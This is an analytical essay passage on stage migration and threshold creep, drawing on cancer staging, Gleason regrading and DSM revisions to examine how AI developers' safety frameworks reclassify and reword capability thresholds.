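Better treatment cannot explain any of these gains, because the two columns describe the same patients. When the researchers used five stages instead of three, 25 per cent of patients changed stage. A classification with more stages has more boundaries, so a change in testing moves more cases across one. The same is presumably true of an AI scheme that adds levels.

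Testa and colleagues also see stage migration in the survival figures in Mountain's *Revisions in the International System for Staging Lung Cancer* (1997). Five-year survival in stage IB was 38 per cent among patients staged before treatment and 57 per cent among patients staged after surgery. In stage IIIA the figures were 13 and 23 per cent. Surgery reveals cancer that scans miss, so some migration is likely. But only people fit enough for an operation get a stage based on surgery, and they would tend to live longer anyway, so migration is probably only part of the explanation.

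### Rereading old biopsies

A change in grading habits can have the same effect as a new machine. Pathologists grade prostate cancer with the Gleason score, which rises as the tumour looks more abnormal. By the early 2000s they seemed to be giving higher scores than they had a decade earlier, so Peter Albertsen and colleagues had old slides graded again. The sample came from 1,858 men aged 70 or younger whose cancer was diagnosed between 1990 and 1992, according to Urology Times' *Decade long Gleason shift may influence study conclusions*.

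The average score rose from 5.95 at the original reading to 6.8 at the new one, although the tissue on the slides was the same. Albertsen and colleagues, who published the study in 2005, then calculated death rates from prostate cancer, adjusted for the men's scores. The rate was 2.08 deaths per 100 men per year with the original scores and 1.50 with the new ones, a fall of 28 per cent, although the deaths themselves were the same. A doctor who compared recent patients with these men, score for score, could easily have credited a new treatment with an improvement that came from the grading.

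Albertsen told Urology Times that anyone who wants to use historical patients for comparison should have their slides read again. He likened the change in grading to inflation, since a dollar no longer buys what it did ten years ago. The comparison fits, except that governments publish an inflation rate every month and nobody had announced that tumors once graded Gleason 6 were now being graded Gleason 7.

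### What a new edition did to oesophageal cancer

Reid, Sanyaolu and colleagues (2011), in *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer*, studied 202 people in South Wales who had surgery between 1998 and 2010. Pathologists had staged them under the sixth edition of TNM, which recorded only whether the lymph nodes contained cancer. Reid and colleagues restaged everyone under the seventh edition, in use from 2010, which also recorded how many nodes did: one or two, three to six, or more than six.

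Twenty-four patients, or 11.9 per cent, changed stage. Twenty moved from stage II to stage I, and four from stage II to stage III.

| Stage | Patients, 6th edition | Patients, 7th edition | Five-year survival, 6th | Five-year survival, 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 23 | 43 | 78% | 62% |
| II | 80 | 56 | 46% | 51% |
| III | 93 | 97 | 18% | 18% |
| IV | 6 | 6 | 0% | 0% |

Here, unlike in Feinstein's study, survival rose in one stage and fell in another. A hospital that switched editions without restaging its old patients might have thought its surgeons had become much worse at treating stage I cancer.

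The table also allows a rough estimate of five-year survival among the 20 patients who moved into stage I. Survival was 78.3 per cent for the original 23 stage I patients and 62.2 per cent for the new group of 43, which implies about 44 per cent for the 20 newcomers (0.622 × 43 − 0.783 × 23 = 8.7, and 8.7 ÷ 20 = 0.44). That is a little lower than the rate for patients who stayed in stage II. The numbers are too small to prove that the newcomers were in the wrong stage, but they do not support the move.

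Reid and colleagues still judged the seventh edition better, particularly its optional "prognostic groups", which also account for the tumour's grade. When they entered both editions' stages and several other factors into one statistical model, only the prognostic group independently predicted survival. A revision can therefore improve prediction while making comparisons with the past misleading.

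Adding biology to breast cancer staging moved far more people. In *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race*, Nittala, Mundra and colleagues (2021) restaged 300 women treated at a hospital in Mississippi, first under the anatomical stages of the seventh edition and then under the prognostic stages of the eighth. Only 38 per cent stayed in the same stage, while 47 per cent moved up and 15 per cent moved down. Some of these moves were small, such as from IA to IB. The study's survival rates for individual stages are too erratic to be much use, because some stages contained fewer than ten women of a given race. But enough women changed stage that a hospital's "stage II" results under one edition are not comparable with those under the other.

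### How a rule on lymph nodes can seem to prove itself

Stage migration can also make a rule look effective. The Commission on Cancer, which accredits American cancer hospitals, requires surgeons performing eligible lung operations to remove lymph nodes from at least three stations in the middle of the chest and one at the root of the lung. Under this rule, Operative Standard 5.8, a hospital must do this in at least 80 per cent of those operations. An earlier rule set a target of ten nodes from anywhere in the chest.

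*What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (Androutsopoulou, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) traces the original rule to cancer registry studies in which patients who had more nodes examined lived longer. In one study of 16,800 patients whose nodes appeared clear, survival improved with the number of nodes examined, up to roughly 11 to 16. The researchers thought this was because staging was more accurate, not because removing the nodes helped, and they were reluctant to name an ideal number. A later analysis of 102,225 operations found no further gain beyond about four or five nodes.

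Staging alone could produce this pattern. If a surgeon removes three clear nodes from a patient but leaves behind a fourth that contains cancer, the patient counts as node-negative and will probably do worse than others in that group. If the surgeon had also removed the fourth node, the patient would have counted as node-positive and would probably have been one of the milder cases in that group. A hospital that starts removing more nodes will therefore report better survival in both groups, even if the extra nodes change nobody's treatment. Androutsopoulou and colleagues point out that this is "exactly the association that is used to justify the metric".

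Comparing all patients together avoids the problem, because no one can migrate out of the whole group. At one large cancer centre, unexpected cancer was found in the nodes more often in operations that met the three-plus-one target than in those that did not (21 per cent against 13 per cent), but overall survival did not differ significantly for patients in clinical stages I and II. A Danish study of 6,615 operations tested a similar recommendation and also found no link with overall survival. Some other studies did find longer survival or fewer recurrences.

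Androutsopoulou and colleagues conclude that a survival benefit in early-stage disease is unproven but not disproved. Surgeons at leading hospitals tend to check nodes carefully even when they miss the formal target, so a comparison there may hide a real benefit. Finding cancer in a node also helps only if doctors act on it. In one American database, just 54.9 per cent of 37,571 patients with stage II to IIIA disease had drug treatment after their operation. The review still supports the standard as a minimum for hospitals, because doctors need an accurate stage to choose a treatment. This seems right, even if the most popular evidence for the standard is partly an illusion.

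In bowel cancer, George, Primrose and colleagues (2006), in *Will Rogers revisited*, followed 3,592 people in southern England for five years. After adjusting for age, stage and other factors, they found that patients with more than ten lymph nodes examined died at 0.78 times the rate of those with four or fewer. The advantage remained when the researchers combined patients of all stages, so stage migration could not be the whole explanation.

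Examining more nodes does not necessarily save lives. If more thorough surgery improved survival, the average number of nodes each surgical team removed should have predicted survival, but it did not. In a smaller sample, pathologists found slightly more nodes in patients whose immune systems had reacted strongly to the tumour (a median of eight, against seven), and these patients also lived longer. George and colleagues suggest that an immune reaction enlarges the nodes and makes them easier to find. If so, a hospital might get credit for thoroughness because its patients had a better outlook.

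### Who revises cancer stages

The American Joint Committee on Cancer began in 1959 as a coalition of six medical organisations. Sixty years later it had 22 sponsoring organisations, according to the ASCO Post's *Eighth Edition of the AJCC Staging Manual Offers a More Personalized Approach*. They include the bodies representing American surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and cancer specialists, so a new edition reaches hospitals with the support of most of the people who have to use it.

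The committee has published eight editions since 1977, roughly five to seven years apart. Byrd and Greene explain the interval as a compromise between editors, who need time for enough important findings to accumulate, and researchers, who need a classification that stays stable long enough to track incidence and survival. Committees have also tried to limit how much each revision changes. When the American and international bodies adopted new stage groups for lung cancer in 1997, Mountain described the aim as grouping patients with similar prospects more accurately "with the least disruption of the present classification".

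When stages change only with each new edition, doctors may wait five years for the official stage to reflect a discovery made a year after publication. The ASCO Post reported that the American committee planned to put periodic updates on its website. The committee has since replaced whole editions with "Version 9" protocols for one cancer at a time, starting with cervical cancer in 2021. The new lung stages took effect this way. A change to one cancer no longer has to wait for all the others, but registries now have to track which version applied to which cancer on which date. The international body still publishes complete editions, so the two systems can differ for the same disease for a few years.

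### The plan for a continuously updated DSM

Psychiatrists waited much longer between editions. DSM-IV appeared in 1994 and DSM-5 in 2013. Since then the American Psychiatric Association has accepted proposals for individual changes through its website. A steering committee and specialist reviewers assess the evidence, members of the public can comment, and the association's assembly and board of trustees give final approval. Prolonged grief disorder entered the manual this way in 2022.

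On 28 January 2026 the association published five papers proposing a larger change. A strategic committee wrote them, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). The board created the committee in 2024, with Maria Oquendo of the University of Pennsylvania as chair, two vice chairs and 14 voting members. The committee suggests renaming the manual the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*, which would keep the initials. These are still proposals, and the manual in use has not changed.

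Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026) reports that the committee wants to replace occasional overhauls with an online manual that changes continuously. It would invite improvements in regular cycles and judge them by published criteria. People who have had a mental illness would take part alongside clinicians and researchers. The structure would also leave room to add biological tests as researchers validate them.

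Those tests could cause a lot of migration. One candidate is C-reactive protein, an inflammation marker that an ordinary blood test can measure. About 27 per cent of people with depression have raised levels, and these patients seem to do better on certain other antidepressants than on SSRIs, the most common kind. Suppose a future version moved them into a separate "inflammatory depression" category. If they respond to SSRIs worse than other patients do, the success rate of SSRIs in ordinary depression would rise as soon as the change took effect, even though no drug had improved.

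The committee also proposes to let clinicians record a broad category, such as psychosis, when they know too little for a specific diagnosis. This is more honest than forcing a guess, but the number of people diagnosed with schizophrenia could then fall simply because more clinicians chose the broad category. Statisticians would have to count both categories to tell whether schizophrenia had become less common.

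Continuous revision would make such problems more frequent, but each would be smaller. Doctors would not have to use criteria that everyone knew were out of date, and a bad change could be reversed within a year or so. But two patients in the same clinical trial might have been diagnosed under different criteria if one joined in March and the other in October. The manual would need numbered versions and an archive of old ones, and doctors would need to record the version beside every diagnosis. Software developers have worked this way for decades, but doctors are less used to it.

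### Staging the same cases under both editions

Some specialists have refused to adopt a new edition. Reid and colleagues reported in 2011 that British pathologists were still staging bowel cancer with the fifth edition of TNM, more than ten years after its publication, because many doubted the evidence for changes in the sixth and seventh. This kept British records consistent over time but made them harder to compare with those of countries that had adopted the newer editions.

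A profession can adopt the new edition and, for a period, classify the same patients under both the old and the new. This produces a table, like the one for South Wales, showing how many patients moved from each stage to another. If stage I survival later drops, readers can use the table to check how much of the drop comes from the new rules. In the South Wales study, the new rules accounted for the entire drop from 78 to 62 per cent.

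Double classification works only if the old records contain the information the new rules require. Reid and colleagues could restage every patient because they had left out anyone whose records did not give the number of affected nodes. They still could not assign a prognostic group to 11 patients, because early pathology reports did not include the tumour's grade. Albertsen's team could regrade its patients' tumours because the slides still existed. The original measurements and specimens are therefore worth storing along with the stage, since nobody knows which details a later edition will use.

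A new edition and a new test also call for different comparisons. If the rules have changed, researchers should apply the old and new rules to the same findings, as in South Wales. If the tests have changed, they should apply the same rules to the findings from the old and new tests, as Feinstein's group did. When both have changed, researchers who make only the first comparison will miss part of the migration.

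When cases can be classified under both editions, there is little reason to keep an outdated one. Losing comparability mostly creates extra bookkeeping, while a patient in the wrong stage may get the wrong treatment. But a committee should still have good evidence that a change improves prediction, because every revision takes work to absorb and some confusion will persist even if the records contain both classifications.

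### Stage migration between AI tiers

The same arithmetic applies to AI models. Suppose a regulator sorts seven models into two tiers and counts each model's harmful incidents per million users each year. The four lower-tier models have rates of 1, 2, 3 and 10, an average of 4. The three higher-tier models have rates of 20, 30 and 40, an average of 30. Evaluators then improve their tests, find that the model with a rate of 10 is more capable than they had thought, and move it to the higher tier.

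The lower tier's average falls from 4 to 2, and the higher tier's falls from 30 to 25. The regulator could truthfully announce that average incidents had halved in one tier and dropped by a sixth in the other, even though no model has become safer and the average across all seven is still about 15.

If the higher tier brings stronger safeguards, a model moved into it may have fewer incidents, which would be a real improvement. Comparing that model's incident rate before and after the move would show whether this happened. Tier averages cannot separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of reclassifying models.

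The problem with the lymph node rule could also arise with AI capability levels. If a government required developers to put more effort into elicitation, more models would qualify for the higher tier. Most of the models that moved would be riskier than those left in the lower tier but less risky than those already in the higher one. Incident rates would then fall in both tiers, and officials might take this as proof that the requirement had prevented harm. They would need the incident rate for all models combined to know whether it had.

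GPT-5.6 Sol could move up from High, since the UK testers suspected that it could do more than it had shown. If later tests put it in Critical, it would probably go from being one of the most dangerous models in High to one of the least dangerous in Critical, so both groups would look safer on average.

Renaming a level can confuse readers even when every case stays in the same level. The first version of "Levels of AGI", in 2023, called its fourth level "Virtuoso", and a later version calls it "Exceptional". The cut-off is the same in both, but a reader who doesn't know about the change could easily take "Virtuoso AGI" in one article and "Exceptional AGI" in another for different levels.

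OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four ratings: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In 2024, the company rated its model o1 Medium for chemical and biological risk. Version 2, from April 2025, dropped the two lower ratings, so a model like o1 would now be below High, together with models that the old framework would have rated Low. Anyone plotting OpenAI's ratings over time has to merge the old Low and Medium or start the chart with Version 2.

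### How developers amend their frameworks

AI developers revise their levels much faster than cancer committees do. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, to version 3.4 in about five months. OpenAI replaced its first framework after 16 months and began rewriting the second after about as long. Google DeepMind reached version 3.1 within two years of publishing its first framework. This pace is defensible because models also change quickly, and a threshold written for last year's systems may be useless for this year's. But it leaves little time to find out whether one version works before the next replaces it.

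The companies also have different procedures for making changes. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. That version promised to publish any change before it took effect and to record the differences in a changelog, which is the most useful commitment of the three for an outsider tracking the changes.

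Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group does the first review and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a safety committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI also commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, the company is to update it at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

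California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a change only after the company has begun to apply it, whereas hospitals usually know about a new edition of the cancer staging manual months before they have to use it.

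In each case the company that must obey the thresholds also has the final say over them. No single hospital can redraw stage III before its next results come out, although the American cancer committee's sponsors have interests of their own. An AI company could partly reassure outsiders by rating its existing models under both the old and new versions whenever it changes a threshold, and publishing both ratings together.

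Separating the two causes of migration, changed definitions and better testing, should be easier for AI than for cancer. Doctors can't give a patient from 1953 a modern scan, but a developer that has kept a model can run new tests on it years later, both with the original tools and computing budget and with better ones. If the old test results already meet the new definition of Critical, the model changed level because the definition changed. If the new test results meet the old definition and the earlier results did not, it changed level because testing improved.

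There are only a few dozen models to rate, so a full table of old and new levels would fit on a page. OpenAI could produce one for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and their predecessors when it replaces version 2 of its framework. Without it, a reader who sees fewer Critical ratings under the new framework will not know whether the models have become less dangerous or OpenAI has changed the definition of Critical.

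## How thresholds drift looser or stricter

Threshold creep is a gradual shift in a cut-off, in either direction, without a matching change in the evidence. A series of small rewordings can move a category further than any committee would have moved it in one step, and critics have accused each major edition of the DSM since 1980 of letting this happen. Creep is harder to measure than to allege, partly because people use the word for several different things.

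### Lower cut-offs, wider concepts and looser use

The psychologist Nick Haslam (2016), in *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder*, distinguishes two ways a concept can expand. Vertical expansion lowers the threshold so milder cases qualify. If a diagnosis used to require three of five symptoms and now requires two, it has expanded vertically. Horizontal expansion adds a new kind of case, as when DSM-5 accepted gambling as an addiction. Concepts can also contract in either way.

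Haslam's clearest example of vertical expansion is the definition of trauma in post-traumatic stress disorder. In 1980, DSM-III required an event outside ordinary human experience that would distress almost anybody. The 1987 revision, DSM-III-R, also accepted threats to a relative or friend. DSM-IV broadened the definition further to include indirect exposure and put more weight on how the person experienced the event.

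People can also apply unchanged criteria more freely, and comparing manuals would not reveal this. Albertsen's team could detect drift in grading habits because it had old prostate biopsies graded again, which kept the tissue the same. The standard for judging a whole diagnostic system can loosen too, as when the DSM-5 team accepted lower kappas than its predecessors had.

"Looser" is an awkward word here because a looser definition can make a policy stricter. A looser definition of depression makes more people eligible for treatment, while a looser definition of a dangerous model puts more models under safeguards. "Wider" and "narrower" are clearer, since a wider category takes in more cases.

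### Two studies of the DSM that seem to disagree

Boysen (2011), in *Revision of the DSM and Conceptual Expansion of Mental Illness*, compared the criteria for 81 disorders across editions of the manual. He judged whether each change would, in theory, let more or fewer people qualify for a diagnosis. He found that the criteria had become more inclusive for 63 per cent of the disorders, and that every edition had moved in that direction.

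Fabiano and Haslam (2020), in *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, counted patients instead. They collected 123 studies in which researchers had diagnosed one group of people under two consecutive editions at the same time. If 15 per cent of a group have a disorder under the new edition and 10 per cent under the old one, the ratio is 1.5. The 476 ratios in these studies averaged 1.0, and disorders that had inflated did not outnumber those that had deflated. In an article for The Conversation, the two researchers give the average for each revision:

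| Revision | New rate ÷ old rate |
|---|---|
| DSM-III to DSM-III-R (1987) | 1.11 |
| DSM-III-R to DSM-IV (1994) | 0.95 |
| DSM-IV to DSM-5 (2013) | 1.01 |

None of the three ratios differed reliably from 1.0. Multiplied together they come to about 1.07, which taken at face value means only 7 per cent more diagnoses after 33 years of revision. Haslam had expected a larger increase, having concluded in 2016 from the text of the manuals that the concept of mental disorder had expanded substantially to cover both new kinds of conditions and milder ones.

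Both studies can be right because they measured different things. Boysen recorded the direction of each change, but not its size. Suppose six disorders in a manual each gain 5 per cent more patients and four each lose 7 per cent. Most definitions have widened, yet the average ratio is 1.00. A change can also widen a definition's wording but add almost no patients, if nearly everyone who meets the new wording already met the old one.

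Reading only the text of a revision can mislead people about whether a threshold became looser or stricter. When researchers applied both editions to the same people, fewer qualified for autism under DSM-5 than under DSM-IV, even though DSM-5 had absorbed Asperger's syndrome, a milder condition, into autism. Haslam cited that change in 2016 as a vertical expansion.

Fabiano and Haslam could not measure horizontal expansion, which they accept has occurred, because a disorder that is new in one edition has no earlier rate to compare with. Their method also misses some vertical expansion. Haslam had counted binge eating disorder as a milder variant of bulimia, but because the manual lists it as a new disorder, it does not raise the ratio for bulimia.

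The ratio also depends on which patients a study includes. If a committee lowered a cut-off from five symptoms to four, a hospital where 95 of 100 patients have at least five symptoms and two have exactly four would go from 95 diagnoses to 97, a ratio of 1.02. A town where 500 people have at least five symptoms and 300 have exactly four would go from 500 diagnoses to 800, a ratio of 1.6. Studies of hospital patients would therefore miss much of the effect on people with mild symptoms, whom critics of the DSM worry about most.

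On the narrower question of whether revisions have generally loosened the criteria for existing disorders, Fabiano and Haslam have the better evidence because, unlike Boysen, they counted diagnoses. Their result also shows why it is useful to distinguish between kinds of creep. If diagnoses of a disorder rise steeply and its criteria have not widened, something else must be the cause, perhaps looser use of the criteria or a real increase in illness.

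### What the average hides

Individual disorders can change a lot even when the average is 1.0. According to The Conversation, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) inflated significantly in DSM-III-R, as did generalised anxiety disorder and several eating disorders in DSM-5. A similar number of disorders deflated.

DSM-5 also raised the age by which ADHD symptoms must have appeared, from 7 to 12. This can only widen the category, but estimates of how much differ greatly. *Implications of Extending the ADHD Age-of-Onset Criterion to Age 12* (Polanczyk et al., 2010) used data on 2,232 British children followed over time and found that the change would add just 0.1 percentage points to the share with ADHD by age 12. *Impact of the DSM-5 Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Age-of-Onset Criterion* (Vande Voort et al., 2014) compared the two rules in Americans aged 12 to 15 and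 found that 7.4 per cent had ADHD under the old rule and 10.8 per cent under the new one.

The British researchers assessed the children at ages 7 and 12, while the Americans relied on parents to remember when symptoms began. Parents of a teenager may well date the first signs too late. If so, the old rule excluded children who actually met it, and part of the American increase corrected that error.

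The best-known change in DSM-5, the removal of the bereavement exclusion, affected few people in any one sample. Under DSM-IV, doctors were generally not supposed to diagnose depression in someone who had lost a loved one within the past two months, unless the symptoms were especially severe. Supporters of the change pointed out that the exclusion had never covered people who became depressed after a divorce or the loss of a job, and that depression after a death can be just as dangerous. Opponents, including Allen Frances, who had led the DSM-IV task force, thought doctors would treat ordinary grief as an illness.

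Suppose a clinic diagnoses depression in 300 patients under the old rule and 305 under the new one, because the old rule excluded five who had recently been bereaved. The ratio is 1.02, which would barely affect the average. But the change determines whether a doctor tells those five people, while they are grieving, that they have a mental disorder. The dispute was about whether doctors should do this, and the ratio doesn't settle that.

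### A thyroid cancer that stopped being cancer

Oncologists have sometimes narrowed a category on purpose. One type of thyroid tumour grows inside a capsule and has cell nuclei like those of papillary thyroid cancer. For decades pathologists called it cancer even when it had not broken through the capsule, and surgeons often removed the whole thyroid and followed up with radioactive iodine.

*Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma* (Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues, 2016) reports a review of old cases by 24 specialist pathologists from seven countries. All 109 patients whose tumours had not invaded the capsule or blood vessels were alive with no sign of disease after 10 to 26 years. Of the 101 patients whose tumours had invaded, 12 had adverse outcomes, including spread to distant organs, and two died of the disease.

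The panel renamed the non-invasive tumour "non-invasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features" (NIFTP), which leaves out the word "cancer". The panel estimated that the change would affect more than 45,000 patients a year worldwide. The World Health Organization adopted the name in its 2017 classification.

With no bad outcomes in 109 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 109, or nearly 3 per cent, by a standard rule of thumb. After reports that a few tumours diagnosed as NIFTP had spread to lymph nodes, the group tightened the definition in 2018 to exclude any tumour with true papillae, the finger-like growths typical of papillary cancer. Evidence supported both revisions, so neither is creep in the sense used here. But the 2016 change does produce stage migration, because it raises the rate of later trouble among patients classed as having cancer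 without making anyone sicker. In the panel's cases, that rate was 12 in 210, or 6 per cent, before the change removed the harmless tumours from the category, and 12 per cent afterwards.

### Whether the lowest-grade prostate tumours are cancer

Urologists have argued for years about doing the same for prostate tumours with a Gleason score of 6, also called Grade Group 1. Eggener, Berlin and colleagues (2022) argued for the change in *Low-Grade Prostate Cancer: Time to Stop Calling It Cancer*. These tumours are very common in older men and, on their own, almost never spread or kill. The word "cancer" frightens many men into unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy, which can leave them impotent or incontinent.

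There is strong evidence that prostate tumours with a score of 6 or lower rarely spread to the lymph nodes. Ross and colleagues (2012) searched the records of 14,123 men whose removed prostates had received such a score, and found only 22 with cancer in the lymph nodes. When pathologists re-examined the slides that were still available, they found higher-grade areas in every tumour. The reviewers may have looked harder because they had a reason to do so with tumours that had spread, but even without the regrading, the rate was below 0.2 per cent.

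Epstein and Kibel (2022) replied in *Renaming Gleason Score 6 Prostate Cancer to Noncancer: A Flawed Idea Scientifically and for Patient Care*. These tumours look like cancer under the microscope, and they can grow out of the prostate and along nerves. More importantly, most men learn their grade from a biopsy, which samples a tiny part of the gland. Among men with a biopsy score of 6 who go on to surgery, often around a third turn out to have a higher-grade tumour that the needle missed. A man told he does not have cancer may also stop attending monitoring.

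Supporters of a new name answer that doctors already monitor people with conditions that are not cancer, such as bowel polyps, and that some men still get treatment they could avoid. In an American registry, Cooperberg and colleagues (2023) found that the share of men with low-risk disease who chose monitoring over immediate treatment rose from about 27 per cent in 2014 to 60 per cent in 2021. Opponents can cite the rise as evidence that practice can improve without a new name, while supporters can cite the two in five men who were still treated immediately in 2021.

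The World Health Organization's 2022 classification kept these tumours as cancer. Cooperberg and other supporters of a change were still arguing for it in *When Is Prostate Cancer Really Cancer?* in 2024. The objection about biopsies seems the strongest argument on either side. A pathologist calls a thyroid tumour NIFTP only after examining its whole capsule, but a prostate biopsy leaves most of the gland unexamined. An AI developer that narrows a danger category likewise needs to be confident that its tests would have found the dangerous cases.

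Drift in grading also helped create the case for renaming, so looser use of one category supported narrowing another. As pathologists moved the more worrying tumours from 6 to 7, those left in 6 were increasingly harmless.

### How AI developers have reworded their thresholds

Anthropic keeps a changelog that gives reasons for most of its revisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives reasons for the company's only completed revision so far. Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) dates the four versions of Google DeepMind's framework and summarises the latest change log. The table lists the main changes to capability thresholds and to the rules for applying them. "Wider" means more models would qualify or need assessment.

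| Developer and date | Change | Effect | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Ability to replicate autonomously now prompts more testing instead of stronger safeguards | Narrower | The ability, at the level first considered, does not need those safeguards |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | New threshold for advancing AI research | Wider | Progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate risks |
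| Anthropic, October 2024 | Argument that a model is far from a threshold replaces tests specified in advance | Vaguer | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | New threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Wider | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Research threshold becomes two | Split | As above |
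| Anthropic, February 2026 | Threshold for automating entry-level research disappears | Narrower | Part of a complete rewrite |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | New wording for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed | To track the threat more closely |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI-driven research gains do not count if overall progress is steady or slowing | Narrower | The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement |
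| OpenAI, April 2025 | Low and Medium disappear | Removed | The two remaining levels match specific commitments |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion leaves the framework | Narrower | Other company policies will cover it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Nuclear and radiological risks become a research topic | Narrower | They do not yet meet the criteria for tracking |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New level for harmful manipulation | Wider | Misuse could cause large-scale harm |
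| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | New Tracked levels below some Critical ones | Wider | Significant risks may appear at lower capability |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Reassessing an updated model now depends on two conditions instead of one | Narrower | Extra detail on risk management |

Six of these changes narrow the thresholds, four widen them and four do neither, so the record does not support the claim that developers only weaken their thresholds. But this count uses Boysen's method on a much smaller sample, and it would change if someone divided the revisions differently. It also gives a reworded condition the same weight as the loss of an entire domain.

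OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework when it decided to track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Within about five months, Google DeepMind added a level for a closely related risk, models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It is hard to see what evidence could have justified both decisions. The companies seem to have disagreed about what their frameworks were for, which is a dispute over horizontal scope rather than where a cut-off should fall.

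The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to OpenAI's removal of the Low and Medium levels and of persuasion. He conceded that the two levels triggered little in practice, but thought they had helped people see how far a model had progressed. He found the case for dropping persuasion unconvincing and noted that the old framework had defined a Critical level for it. He was probably right about the lower levels, because a scale that starts at High cannot show a model getting closer to it. Google DeepMind has since added a lower tier of its own.

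OpenAI also kept the label High but changed its definition, narrowing it in biology and widening it in cybersecurity. In 2023, a model could reach High in biology by helping an expert develop a novel threat. Version 2 reserves such help for Critical, at least when the threat is highly dangerous, and bases High on helping novices make known weapons. In cybersecurity, the first version generally required attacks on hardened targets, while under version 2 automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets are enough.

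### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research more often than any other. From March 2025 this threshold had two levels, a lower one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatically speeding up progress. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level. Version 3.0 of its policy, which came two weeks later, dropped that level.

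A model reaches the current threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities are advancing at twice the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. In April 2026 the company explained that "twice the rate" meant progress in AI, not researchers' productivity. Doubling each researcher's output may not double progress, so the threshold is harder to meet under this reading than under the other.

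The July revision dealt with a less obvious case, in which progress would have fallen by half without AI because other sources of improvement were running out, but AI research tools kept it level. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the trend might just be continuing. That is reasonable if the purpose is to detect runaway acceleration, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without reaching the threshold by this route. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that earlier, easier-to-measure ones may be sensible.

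Removing the entry-level threshold was only partly a weakening, because a separate threshold in Version 3.4 now covers some of what it covered. This threshold applies to AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. Such a system needs only a moderate ability to act independently, so it may reach the threshold well before it could replace a research department.

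The change in wording on novel weapons is even harder to classify as looser or stricter. The 2025 threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The 2026 threshold covers models that can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists on a team with perhaps millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. This team is smaller than a state programme, which widens the category, but the model has to do more for it, which narrows the category. Only applying both versions to actual models would show which change matters more.

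### Drift without a new definition

A threshold with fixed wording can still move if it compares a model with something that changes. If "significant help" meant help beyond what people could already get from public tools, every new release would raise the threshold, and a model that counted as dangerous in 2024 might not in 2026. Anthropic guards against this in its novel-weapons threshold by suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind, according to Rijo, measures help against a baseline with no generative AI. These fixed baselines are among the best features of the current frameworks. But rivals' models can affect what Google DeepMind and OpenAI require once a model has reached a capability level.

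Rules about when to test can drift as well. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework called for a further risk assessment if an updated model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 calls for one only if Google DeepMind also believes that the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The new version also lets the company revise an alert threshold, an early warning set below a Critical level, after a model has reached it, if the model is still far from the Critical level and its risks remain acceptable. Both changes may save pointless work, and a badly placed alert threshold should be moved. But if the company can revise a threshold after a model reaches it, there should be a public record of each change.

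*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judges the revision an improvement overall, mainly because of the Tracked levels and stronger security. It also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement. If the company began to apply an unchanged rule more loosely, the change would be hardest to detect where the framework relies on that judgement.

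OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra may be a sign of looser use. In announcing the rating, OpenAI summarised Critical as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Unlike the formal definition, this summary omits how severe the flaws must be and could allow some human involvement. Public announcements have to simplify, so this is weak evidence of a change in practice. But if staff applied the simpler version, the Critical category became wider without any revision to the framework.

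### Rating one model under two versions

Fabiano and Haslam's design would suit AI thresholds well. Assessors would rate the same test results for each model under both the old and the new wording. If 8 of 20 models reached High under the old wording and 10 did under the new, the ratio of new to old would be 1.25.

With so few models, a single average would be even less informative than it is for the DSM. The results would need to list each model that moved and its domain, because in an average a looser cyber threshold could cancel out a stricter biological one. Domains that exist in only one version, such as persuasion, would need a separate list because no ratio can be calculated for them.

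Disagreement between assessors is a bigger problem. If two people often rate the same file differently under the same wording, a change of level between versions may be noise. Several assessors should therefore work independently, each rating every model under both versions, with half starting from the old one. Some should also rate the same files twice under one version, to show how many models change level when the definition stays the same.

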